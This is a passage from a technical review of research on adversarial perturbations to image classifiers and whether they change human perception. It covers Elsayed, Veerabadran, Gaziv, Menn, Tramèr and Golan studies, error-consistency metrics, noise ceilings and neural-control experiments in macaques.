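Zhou and Firestone's conclusion is partly right. People can often tell a network's label from a random one, and some fooling images resemble their labels. But Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that subjects recognised most of the objects. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier has to return a label either way, so it can't indicate whether an image appears to be an object or only looks like one. Most of their subjects couldn't indicate this either.

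The test with altered digits is the most similar to the 2018 study. The digits came from Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian attack on an undefended network. Subjects could not choose the original digit, but they still chose the network's digit only 16% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. In the 2018 study, 2% of the undefended model's digits fooled people outright. Both results suggest that people rarely share an undefended network's errors on such pictures.

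### Brief viewing

Unlike a fooling image, an altered photograph starts out as a picture of something, which people usually recognise easily. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, limited viewing time so that people would make mistakes even on unaltered photographs. The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

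Elsayed and colleagues made the perturbations by attacking ten undefended networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of the picture. The largest change to a pixel was 32 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, four times the common benchmark limit of 8. People could see the perturbation, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the original object.

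More errors on altered photographs could simply mean that the perturbation had spoiled the images. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation upside down, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the photograph. On two networks not used to make the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the inverted ones changed at most 1.5% of answers.

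People also made more errors with upright perturbations than with inverted ones. This was true of 22 of 35 subjects shown cats and dogs, 16 of 24 shown spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 shown vegetables. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimate from these data that the upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), with a Cohen's d of 0.66. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and values near 0.2 are usually called small and those near 0.5 medium.

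An inverted perturbation is an imperfect control because it can cover different parts of the image. For example, the upright perturbation may hide a cat's ears while the inverted one falls on the carpet. Even with unlimited time, people misclassified 13.5% of the cats and dogs with upright perturbations and 8.9% of those with inverted ones. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden details may explain part of the effect.

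Another condition in the original study deals with this problem better. Elsayed and colleagues showed people objects that matched neither button, such as an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and made them answer "cat" or "dog". Merely degrading the airplane image would give people no reason to prefer either answer. They still chose the attacker's target more than half the time for all three pairs of animals or vegetables, so the perturbations carried some information about the target.

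### Small changes with unlimited viewing

To test smaller changes, Veerabadran and colleagues instead showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People could look for as long as they liked. The perturbations came from six networks trained on ImageNet and changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps.

They ran three versions of the experiment, each with almost 400 people, because each had a weakness that another could address:

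- In one, both pictures showed the class in the question, and the attack had made one more typical of it for the networks and the other less typical. The question was natural, but people might simply have chosen the sharper picture. They chose the one that the networks favoured 3 to 5 points more often than the 50% expected from guessing.
- In another, the photograph showed something else, and one picture had the perturbation for the target class while the other had its mirror image. The two changes had the same size and statistics. The bias towards the target was 5 to 7 points.
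- In the last, the two pictures had different targets, and the question alternated between them. A general liking for one picture could not produce a bias towards both targets. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for all four budgets together. The bias grew with the budget, and even a 2-step change had a reliable effect (Cohen's d of about 0.2).

This is convincing evidence that people are slightly sensitive to the same patterns as undefended networks, but people can show a bias above chance even if the perturbations rarely fool them. In the version with two targets, at the smallest budget, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If people either responded to the perturbation or guessed, they responded to it on only 4% of trials, since $0.04+0.96/2=0.52$. The same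 calculation gives about 71% for the network.

People could also answer the question without getting the photograph wrong, because they can decide which of two omelettes looks more like a cat while knowing that both are omelettes. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, the participants made few errors, even at 16 steps.

### Error consistency

Another approach ignores the labels and asks whether people and a model find the same pictures difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this error consistency. Two observers agree on a picture if both classify it correctly or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is

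$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 pictures and a model on 70. The agreement expected by chance is $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=0.62$. If they agree on 74 pictures, kappa is $0.12/0.38$, or about 0.32. They both miss 12 pictures, where chance would give 6. Kappa is 0 when their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 when their errors always fall on the same pictures.

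Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard ImageNet networks. One test used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50. AlexNet, a much older network, scored 0.080 with people. Networks agreed far more with one another. The kappa between a ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the brain was 0.711. All 16 networks had ordinary training, so these results don't show the effect of a defence.

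According to Veerabadran and colleagues, a larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos and others, 2021), found that machines had become more robust than people to some kinds of image noise, but their errors still differed systematically from people's.

Kappa is uncertain when the test set is small. With the accuracies in the example and 160 pictures, two unrelated observers would get a kappa between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of experiments. With 1,280 pictures, the range shrinks to about ±0.05. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) focuses on this problem and also discusses a proposal to rescale kappa between its theoretical limits, so that it depends less on accuracy. In the example, kappa cannot exceed 0.74, because the model misses ten more pictures than the person.

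Error consistency is a poor test of legitimate errors for two other reasons. First, it counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if a person calls an altered 0 an 8 and the model calls it a 3. Second, if the test contains only successful attacks, the model's accuracy is 0. Observed and expected agreement then both equal the share of pictures that people got wrong, so kappa is 0 even if all of their wrong answers match the model's.

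For attacked pictures, comparing the labels themselves makes more sense. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) does this for silhouettes of objects by counting how often a model's label matches the most common answer from ten people. A shared mistake counts as agreement only if the label is the same. On the silhouettes, this score did not correlate with accuracy, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily closer to people's answers.

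### Controls for a test of legitimate errors

Experimenters testing whether a defence makes errors more legitimate should compare perturbations of the same size, since robust models usually take larger changes to fool. Elsayed and colleagues scaled every perturbation in a condition to the same maximum size, and experimenters could do this for robust and undefended models at several maximum sizes. Keeping only the successful attacks would undo some of the matching, since the few small perturbations that fool the robust model may be on pictures that were already ambiguous.

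Perturbations of the same size can differ in how visible they are. In the mirror-image experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people saw more distortion in the picture with the original perturbation, though further checks suggested that this had not affected their choices. A study of robust models could include mirrored perturbations and ask separate subjects how distorted each picture looks.

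The undefended model should have the same architecture and training data as the robust one. Its pictures are needed as a baseline because people choose an undefended network's target slightly more often than chance, so a small bias towards a robust model's target would not by itself show that the defence helped. Showing the two models' pictures side by side can also reveal differences that separate tests miss. When Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations from two types of network separately, people chose the target 51.5% of the time for one and 52.5% for the other, with no clear difference. When people compared the two types directly, they strongly preferred one (Cohen's d = 0.91).

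Subjects should not know the original label, the target or which model the picture came from. Offering only the original digit and the target as answers gives both away, so people don't have to think of the target themselves. Typed answers avoid this for digits. For photographs, a fixed list can include the original class, the target and several other labels that fit the picture about equally well.

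Finally, the results need a noise ceiling, which is the best agreement with human answers that any predictor could reach, given that people differ among themselves. Let $q_{ik}$ be the share of people who give picture $i$ the label $k$. If a predictor must give one label per picture, it does best by always choosing the most common one. For $n$ pictures, the ceiling is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k q_{ik}$$

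If 90%, 60% and 50% of people give the most common answers to three pictures, a model that gives one answer per picture can match at most 67% of people's answers on average. A model that matches 60% reaches nine tenths of that maximum.

With few subjects, this formula gives too high a value, because the most common answer's lead is partly luck. If ten people choose between two labels by flipping coins, the larger group contains 62% of them on average, although nobody can predict a new person's answer more than half the time. To correct this, experimenters can use a leave-one-out calculation, which predicts each person's answers from the most common answers among the others. For the coin flips, this gives 50% on average. In other cases, the leave-one-out value tends to be slightly too low, because the remaining people may not show which answer is really the most common, so the two calculations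 give a range.

Agreement between pairs of people can be lower than the highest agreement a predictor could reach with people, so it is not a substitute for that ceiling. If 70% of people call a picture a 3 and 30% call it an 8, two random people agree 58% of the time, but a predictor that always answers 3 agrees with 70% of them.

The ceiling should be calculated separately for each model's pictures. Suppose people give the target label 45% of the time for both a robust model's pictures and an undefended model's. If the ceiling is 50% for the robust model's pictures, they are ambiguous, and the model's errors are about as close to people's answers as they could be. If the ceiling is 90% for the undefended model's pictures, people mostly agree on what those pictures show, but their answer differs from the model's about half the time.

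## Perturbations that change what people see

When an attacker perturbs a photograph to fool an undefended artificial neural network (ANN), people usually still see the original object. When the target is an adversarially trained network, a perturbation under the same size limit often changes what people see, and it can make them see a category the attacker chose. The best evidence comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They attacked undefended and robust versions of one network, using the same photographs and size limits for both. The 2018 study of handwritten digits lacked this control.

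### Why an attack on a robust model draws the target

Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a picture of a cat as a dog. As in the analysis by Etmann and colleagues, the size of the change needed is roughly the gap between the cat and dog scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient. If the gap is 6 and the gradient has length 12, the attacker needs a change of about 0.5. If a defence reduces the gap to 3 and the gradient's length to 0.3, the attacker needs a change of about 10. The estimate is less reliable for a change that large, because the gradient varies along the way, but it shows why an attack on a robust model has to alter the picture more.

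A bigger change doesn't have to resemble anything, since an attacker could add more static. The direction of the change depends on which patterns the network still uses after training. A pattern here is a set of pixel changes with an l2 length of 1, and its strength is how much of it a picture contains. An attacker who can make changes with an l2 length of up to 3 can raise or lower that strength by up to 3.

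Adversarial training stops a network from relying on weak patterns that an attacker can easily reverse, as in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial dataset. A broad pattern, such as the shape of the muzzle, might have an average strength of 8 in dogs and −8 in cats. An attack of size 3 still leaves a typical dog with a strength of 5, so the network can keep using this pattern. To make the adversarially trained network label a typical cat as a dog, the attacker must change the muzzle pattern by more than 8, which moves it more than halfway to a typical dog's muzzle.

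The attacker also recomputes the gradient after every step, so a later step can extend a shape that an earlier one began, such as the edge of an ear.

Real networks combine patterns in more complicated ways, and this argument doesn't guarantee that people will see a dog. A pattern can be hard to reverse and still mean nothing to a person, so only an experiment with people can show whether the attack has produced something they recognise.

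In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this kind of attack to make pictures. They started from a blurry random image and repeatedly changed it to raise a robust classifier's score for a chosen class, until an object of that class appeared. With the same classifier and much the same procedure, they filled in missing parts of photographs, sharpened small pictures and turned rough sketches into more realistic images. The classifier had not been trained to generate images, as programs for these tasks usually are. The results show that following a robust model's gradient can produce recognisable objects when the attacker can change the picture a lot. They don't show how small a change is enough to alter what a person sees.

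### Steering people's answers

Gaziv and colleagues measured this with four versions of a ResNet-50, which they called guides because the perturbations followed their gradients. One was undefended, and the other three were adversarially trained with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The photographs came from ImageNet classes merged into nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

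Each photograph underwent two kinds of repeated gradient attack. The disruption attack moved the guide's prediction away from the correct category without specifying a new one, while the targeted attack moved it towards one of the eight other categories.

The 119 subjects took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and then nine buttons, one per category, whose positions changed on every trial. They had unlimited time to choose the category that best described the picture. Each session had 100 main trials, plus some trials with unaltered photographs and some with a plain blue circle or triangle. Gaziv and colleagues used the answers to the blue shapes to measure how often each person pressed a button carelessly, and corrected the results for this.

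As a further comparison, they blended photographs with random pictures from the target category, keeping the change within the same budget.

| Source of the perturbation | Disruption attack | Targeted attack | Budget at which 10% of answers name the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended guide | Very little effect on people | No effect | Not reached |
| Guide trained at 1 | Weaker than the guide trained at 3 | Weaker than the guide trained at 3 | 196 |
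| Guide trained at 3 | About 90% of answers leave the original category at budget 30 | About 60% of answers name the target at budget 30 | 9 |
| Guide trained at 10 | Less effective than the guide trained at 3 at the same budget | Reliable steering | 11 |
| Blending with a target picture | Not applicable | No effect up to budget 30 | 47 |

The thresholds of 47 and 196 are odd, because Gaziv and colleagues write that they calculated them from curves between 0 and 30, and the largest attack budget they list is 50. The ranking of the guides is probably more reliable than those two values.

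The 90% figure is close to chance. Someone who pressed one of the nine buttons at random would choose a category other than the original eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time. The disruption attack may therefore have made a dog look like something else, or it may only have made the dog unrecognisable.

Under the targeted attack, people named the attacker's chosen category about 60% of the time, or about 55% after correcting for guessing. Random guessing would name it only 11% of the time. The attack therefore did more than ruin the picture, because a ruined picture would give people no reason to prefer that category.

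A change of this size is not enough by itself to confuse people, since the undefended guide's perturbations were as large and did not confuse them. Adding real features of the target category is not enough either. Blending does that, but at budget 30 it adds only a faint copy of a whole photograph, which people ignored. With the same budget, the robust guides produced changes that people noticed.

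The effect also occurred with photographs that were unfamiliar to the guide. At budget 30, people named the target 51% of the time for pictures of the same nine categories from other sources, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for pictures that began as random noise, although these last pictures often looked unconvincing for some categories. Gaziv and colleagues also mixed two targets, such as a frog and a bird, in one picture, and people often divided their answers between the two. Attacks towards new animal categories also worked, but less well on average.

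Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds, and people could still name the wrong animal at the longest viewing time. By contrast, the studies of undefended models had found clear errors with very brief viewing or a small bias in side-by-side comparisons.

These results strongly support the error claim, but only for particular kinds of robust model. All the guides had the same architecture. The one trained at a budget of 1 steered people poorly, and networks trained on l-infinity attacks steered them significantly less well than those trained on l2 attacks. Many benchmark models use l-infinity training, so their errors may look less reasonable than those in the main experiment.

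The nine buttons also included the target, so people never had to think of it themselves. Gaziv and colleagues don't give a noise ceiling for the altered pictures, which makes it hard to tell whether 60% is close to the best possible agreement. Reznik and colleagues point out that a model's perturbations can also affect people when the model and people share only some of their criteria. The model's boundary between dogs and cats may still differ from people's.

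### Image budgets and training budgets

The image budget limits how much the picture shown to people can change, while the training budget limits the attacks used to train the guide network. The most striking results combine an image budget of 30 with a training budget of 3, so the changes that misled people were much larger than those the guide network had been trained to resist.

The photographs have 150,528 values between 0 and 1. The l2 distance between an all-black and an all-white picture is the square root of that number, or about 388, and Gaziv and colleagues found a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet pictures. If an attacker spreads a budget evenly over all the values, each one changes by the budget divided by 388:

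| l2 budget | Change to each value | Steps on the 255-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 7 |
| 30 | 0.077 | 20 |

An l2 budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between photographs, but people can often see the change. Veerabadran and colleagues changed values by at most 16 steps when they used undefended models, and changing every value by that much in a picture of this size would give an l2 norm of about 24.

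Gaziv and colleagues call a norm of 30 a low budget because people can still recognise photographs after random changes of that size. Random noise is spread across the picture, so it rarely forms an ear or a wing. Their result shows that the norm of a change is a poor guide to how much it affects what people see, since changes of norm 30 can either preserve or replace the category people perceive.

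For the guide trained with a budget of 3, one answer in ten named the target when the image budget was 9. The experiment therefore mostly shows how the model fails when the attacker exceeds the training budget. A robust model could make strange errors within that budget even if its errors beyond it are reasonable.

People were also more stable than the networks. For a fair comparison, Gaziv and colleagues tested the pictures on a second network, trained in the same way as the guide but from a different random start. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to move people out of the original category as often as they moved this second network. The gap was far larger for undefended networks, because the perturbations strongly affected a second undefended network but barely affected people.

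### Steering neurons in monkeys

A perturbation could also affect the brain without changing the category a person reports. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control neurons in three macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that primates use to recognise objects.

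On the first day of each experiment, the researchers recorded how about ten sites in a monkey's IT cortex responded to thousands of photographs, with each site picking up several neurons at once. Overnight, they fitted a ResNet-50 with an l2 training budget of 2 to these responses. They then used the model to design perturbations for new photographs, intended to make chosen sites more active without changing the others' activity. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs.

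Each change was measured in units of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary photographs. A site's normal responses span about $4\sigma$ from weakest to strongest. Across four experiments that targeted combinations of sites, the average change in the intended direction was $2.7\sigma$, about two and a half times the size of the side effects. In one example with a single target site, ordinary photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the altered ones produced 514 on average.

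The model predicted even better control than the perturbations achieved. It also predicted that no fixed perturbation would work on every photograph, so the researchers had to design one for each photograph, as an attacker does.

The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to the same visual experience. A large change in these neurons' activity therefore doesn't show that the monkeys saw a different object. The monkeys only had to look at a dot, not categorise the pictures. The main experiments used no undefended guide, so they can't show that the defence was responsible for the control.

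Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They fitted an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one to neural sites in face-selective parts of two macaques' IT cortex. Both models predicted the responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. For the five most reliable sites, the researchers then used each model to make 11 versions of each of ten photographs, designed to raise or lower a site's response in regular steps.

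If a model captures what a site responds to, the site's activity should follow those steps. The average correlations between the intended and recorded responses were:

| | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second monkey | 0.308 | 0.711 |

The robust model's pictures emphasised the outlines of faces, while the ordinary model's changed local textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made pictures for which one model predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses.

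This was a small test, with five sites per animal and one network of each kind. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes a larger project with five macaques and recordings from two earlier visual areas as well as IT cortex. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Prince, Wang and colleagues as showing that adversarially trained models give stronger neural control than non-robust ones.

Two models can predict neurons equally well but differ greatly in how well they control them. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain this with linear regression. A model predicts a neuron's response by multiplying each feature of a picture by a weight and adding up the results. To control the neuron, the model has to change the picture in the direction of the weights. Errors in the weights of features that hardly vary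 in natural photographs barely affect the predictions, but they can make the model change the picture in the wrong direction.

Suppose a neuron responds only to feature A, which has a variance of 1 in natural photographs. Feature B is unrelated to A and has a variance of 0.01. A model that wrongly gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 5 still predicts the neuron's responses with a correlation of 0.89, because B varies so little. But changing a picture by one unit along the model's weights raises A by only $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.2. Most of the change is in B, which doesn't affect the neuron.

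Wang and colleagues expect fine, high-frequency detail to behave like feature B, and the models that failed at control tended to produce it. An undefended network's perturbation may fail to affect people for a similar reason, if most of its budget goes to detail that influences the network but not them.

### Shapes in undefended models' perturbations

Perturbations made with undefended networks can also contain recognisable content. Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations from such networks, and people could usually name the photograph's original class from the result. This suggests that single perturbations may contain meaningful shapes hidden under noise.

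Menn and colleagues' method relies on different networks sharing the useful parts of their gradients more than the noise. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they made ten slightly noisy copies and attacked every copy with each of their 270 networks, which gave 2,700 perturbations per photograph. Averaging these perturbations keeps what the networks have in common, and would shrink the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2700}$, or about 52, if the noise in each were independent. The real reduction is probably smaller, since ten perturbations from one network are unlikely to be fully independent.

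For the human test, Menn and colleagues used an untargeted attack. They split the perturbations into four sets, and 12 people labelled each set. They left out the highest and lowest scores in each set before averaging. They had no people label perturbations from a single network, so a machine had to provide that comparison. A network that they had not used to make the averaged perturbations looked at both kinds:

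| Repeated gradient attack | From one network | Averaged over 270 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations from which the test network named the original class | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy of four networks on the altered photographs (81.8% before the attack) | 63.3% | 13.2% |

With 20 possible classes, 5.5% is about chance. Averaging made the perturbations recognisable and much better at fooling other networks. For the second row, Menn and colleagues gave all perturbations the same size, so larger changes don't explain the stronger attack.

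The recognisable parts caused much of the drop in accuracy. When Menn and colleagues applied only the part of the perturbation that lay on the object, the four networks' accuracy fell to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. When they applied only the part on the background, accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%, although the background covered more of the picture.

People in this experiment recognised the object that was already in the photograph. An untargeted attack on a photograph of a shark produces a faint negative of the shark, which lowers the contrast of the features the networks use. Menn and colleagues reversed that negative and adjusted its brightness and contrast before showing it to people. Someone who recognises the shark in it is seeing the features that the attack weakens, not the wrong class that the networks chose.

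There is less evidence about targeted attacks. In two examples, averaged perturbations gave a Siamese cat orange fur and bolder stripes when the target was a tiger, and gave a hen a larger, redder crest when the target was a cock. Menn and colleagues deliberately chose similar classes because there are many ways to turn, say, a car into a snake, and different networks' changes tend to cancel out when averaged. They did not test these pictures on people.

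This fits the finding that an undefended guide hardly affected people. A single undefended network's perturbation may contain a little of what people recognise, but too little for them to notice. With a robust network, much more of the perturbation seems to be recognisable without any averaging. So the two kinds of model may differ only in degree. On handwritten digits, Menn and colleagues could see clear features even in perturbations from single undefended networks.

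They suggest that adversarial training removes noise from the gradient, much as averaging does, because noise makes the gradient longer without making the model more accurate. They add that a penalty on the gradient's l2 norm spreads weight evenly over pixels that carry the same information, which fills in missing parts of a shape.

The second part of this explanation depends on the norm used for the attacks. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and a linear classifier needs weights on them that add up to 1. Weights of 1 and 0 have an l2 norm of 1, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have an l2 norm of 0.71, so training on l2 attacks favours the even split. Both choices have an l1 norm of 1, so training on l-infinity attacks favours neither. This might be one reason why l-infinity-trained networks were worse at steering people, but nobody has tested it.

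### When the model's "error" is correct

Standard tests count a model's new label for an attacked picture as an error even when people would also relabel the picture. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how often people would do so on CIFAR-10 at the common l-infinity budget of 8/255. Their most robust model classified about 74% of the test pictures correctly under AutoAttack. They estimated that people's accuracy levels off near 90%, based on a small study in which people labelled attacked pictures that this model had misclassified.

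These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the model's failures are unfair. The model fails on about 26 of every 100 pictures, and people would fail on about 10. If people make mistakes only on pictures where the model also fails, their 10 failures make up nearly 40% of the model's 26. The share would be lower if some of their mistakes were on other pictures.

A perturbation can stop people from seeing the original object in a picture without making them see what the model reports. They might see a blur, or a frog where the model answers "dog". The 40% is therefore an upper estimate of the errors that are legitimate because people would make them too. It still shows that a large part of the gap between today's robust accuracy and 100% may come from the test.

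The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which is about 84% of the estimated human limit of 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to results from models with different sizes and amounts of training data, and these curves predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. A model that scored well above that limit would have to keep giving the original label to pictures that people no longer label that way.

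This limit applies only to one dataset, one perturbation budget and pictures made by attacking one model. An attack on an undefended model would probably leave more pictures recognisable, so people's limit on those pictures should be higher. A fair comparison needs new human labels for the pictures made by attacking each model.

### When the model should have changed its answer

Standard tests can also overstate a model's robustness. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to an input that alter the correct answer but not the model's answer. They call a model with this weakness excessively invariant.

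A simple classifier of handwritten digits shows how this can happen. Suppose every pixel in the original image is either 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.4 can never affect this classifier, because every pixel still rounds to its original value. But the attacker can take a white 3 on a black background and brighten the missing strokes of an 8 to 0.4. A person sees grey strokes that complete the 8, while the classifier's rounding restores the original 3.

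This classifier has perfect robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4 on all test pictures it originally labelled correctly. The new picture counts as a success under the standard test because the classifier still labels it 3.

Tramèr and colleagues built pictures like this for real models that classify handwritten digits, and had people label them. They kept the changes small enough that the models were robust to them. Some of the models were certifiably robust, meaning a mathematical proof shows that no change up to a set size can alter the model's answer for a given picture. People's labels changed anyway, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the model's unchanged answer is still right.

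They also found that defences against ordinary attacks made models less accurate on these pictures. They traced the problem to features in standard datasets that predict the label but are more robust than the label. The pattern of pixels above 0.5 in the example above is one such feature. It predicts the digit in every ordinary picture, but it stays the same when the picture is changed so that people see a different digit.

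The conflict becomes clear if the test uses people's labels instead of the original one. Let $f(x)$ be the model's label for a picture, $h(x)$ the label that most people give it, and $y$ the original label. The standard test and the alternative require, for every change $\delta$ within the budget,

$$f(x+\delta)=y \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x+\delta)=h(x+\delta)$$

If people still label the picture $y$ after every change within the budget, the two tests give the same result. If even one allowed change leads people to label it differently, no model can pass both tests on that picture, because the standard test still requires the answer $y$ for the altered version, which is now wrong by human judgement.

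Researchers can ask people about only a limited number of pictures, so they rarely know $h(x+\delta)$ for every allowed change. They can still look for budgets at which the two tests start to conflict. In the experiment with nine categories, people named the new category in about one answer in ten when shown pictures with perturbations of norm 9 from the guide trained at 3. Training with a budget of 10 aims to make a network keep the original label under all changes up to that size, including these. Most people probably still saw the original animal, so the conflict may have been mild. At a budget of 30, where most people named the attacker's category, the same training would often teach the network the wrong answer.

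## Images on which robust models and people disagree

People and robust models can disagree sharply about pictures outside the region that adversarial training covers. Reznik and colleagues built 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models gave different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between those labels. People mostly agreed with one another, but they matched each model about half the time. This is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem, because every answer had to match one of the two, so their agreement rates had to average one half. Other robust models matched people about two times out of three, still well below people's agreement with one another.

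### Controversial stimuli

Adversarial training and the usual robustness tests make only small changes to ordinary photographs and assume that the original label stays correct. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) proposed a test with neither restriction. A controversial stimulus is an image built so that two models confidently give it different labels. Each person's answer is therefore evidence against at least one of the models. The experimenter doesn't need to know the correct label beforehand, because people's answers supply it.

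Both models can also be wrong. In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, a Zuckerman Institute interview about the method, Kriegeskorte says that one model may classify an image as a 3 and the other as a 7 when people see no digit in it.

Ordinary pictures test models less well than pictures chosen to make them disagree, because accurate models give nearly all ordinary pictures the same labels even if they rely on different features. Golan and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in a photograph, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. Its answers would match people's on ordinary photographs. To show that it relies on the camera traces, an experimenter needs pictures in which the traces and the animal point to different answers. The experimenter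 can find them by searching for pictures that a second classifier labels differently.

To make a picture that model A labels 7 and model B labels 3, Golan and colleagues maximise a score:

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

Here $p_A(7)$ is the probability that model A gives to a 7 being in the picture. Golan and colleagues let the models report several digits at once, or none, so the score also has to include the probability each model gives to the other's digit being absent. Suppose A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.20 to 7. The score is the smallest of $p_A(7)$, $1 - p_A(3)$, $p_B(3)$ and $1 - p_B(7)$, which are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. It is therefore 0.80, just above the threshold of 0.75 used in the study.

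The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score, with no limit on the total change. Golan and colleagues recommend starting from noise because anything people then recognise must come from the models. If the search started from a handwritten 8, people might see remnants of the 8 that neither model needed.

### Robust models against undefended ones

Golan and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 30 people saw 720 controversial images from nine digit classifiers, along with 100 ordinary MNIST digits. In the second, 60 people judged images from seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, and each half of the group saw a different set of 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs. For every image, people rated from 0% to 100% how likely each of the ten classes was to be present. The table gives the average correlation between people's ratings and the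 probabilities some of the models assigned.

| Data | Model | Controversial images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended | 0.434 | 0.919 |
| | Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| | Adversarially trained, l2 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| | Generative | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| | Undefended, first trained on ImageNet | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| | Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 0.340 | 0.696 |
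| | Adversarially trained, l2 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| | Hybrid generative | 0.351 | 0.827 |

On CIFAR-10, both robust models predicted people's ratings of the controversial images about twice as well as these undefended models. On the digits, the model trained against l2 attacks did much better than the undefended one, but the model trained against l-infinity attacks did hardly any better. An ordinary network that had also learned from pictures of non-digits scored 0.498, ahead of the l-infinity model. On ordinary images, the robust models predicted people's ratings less well than the undefended ones did.

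The images are consistent with these scores. People saw nothing meaningful in images generated to make two undefended models disagree. When one of the two digit models had been trained on l2 attacks, the images contained traces of digits, and people tended to read them as that model did. This is probably because, as with targeted attacks, only larger, visible shapes change an l2-trained model's answer.

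Two robust models should then both require visible shapes, but Reznik and colleagues report that pairs of robust models in the earlier study often produced unrecognisable images. The shapes that favour a cat may disrupt those that favour a horse, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The CIFAR-10 ratings also reflect the instructions. In pilot runs, some people had rated every class at zero unless the image was natural. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to give any such category at least 25%, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. Participants may have reported faint resemblances they would otherwise have ignored.

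In each experiment, a model without adversarial training best predicted human judgements. For digits, it was a generative classifier, which learns what the pictures of each class look like as well as how to tell the classes apart. It has a separate network for each digit and chooses the digit whose network best accounts for the picture. This approach reportedly fails on CIFAR-10, so Golan and colleagues used a hybrid there, an ordinary classifier that also learns to estimate how probable a picture is.

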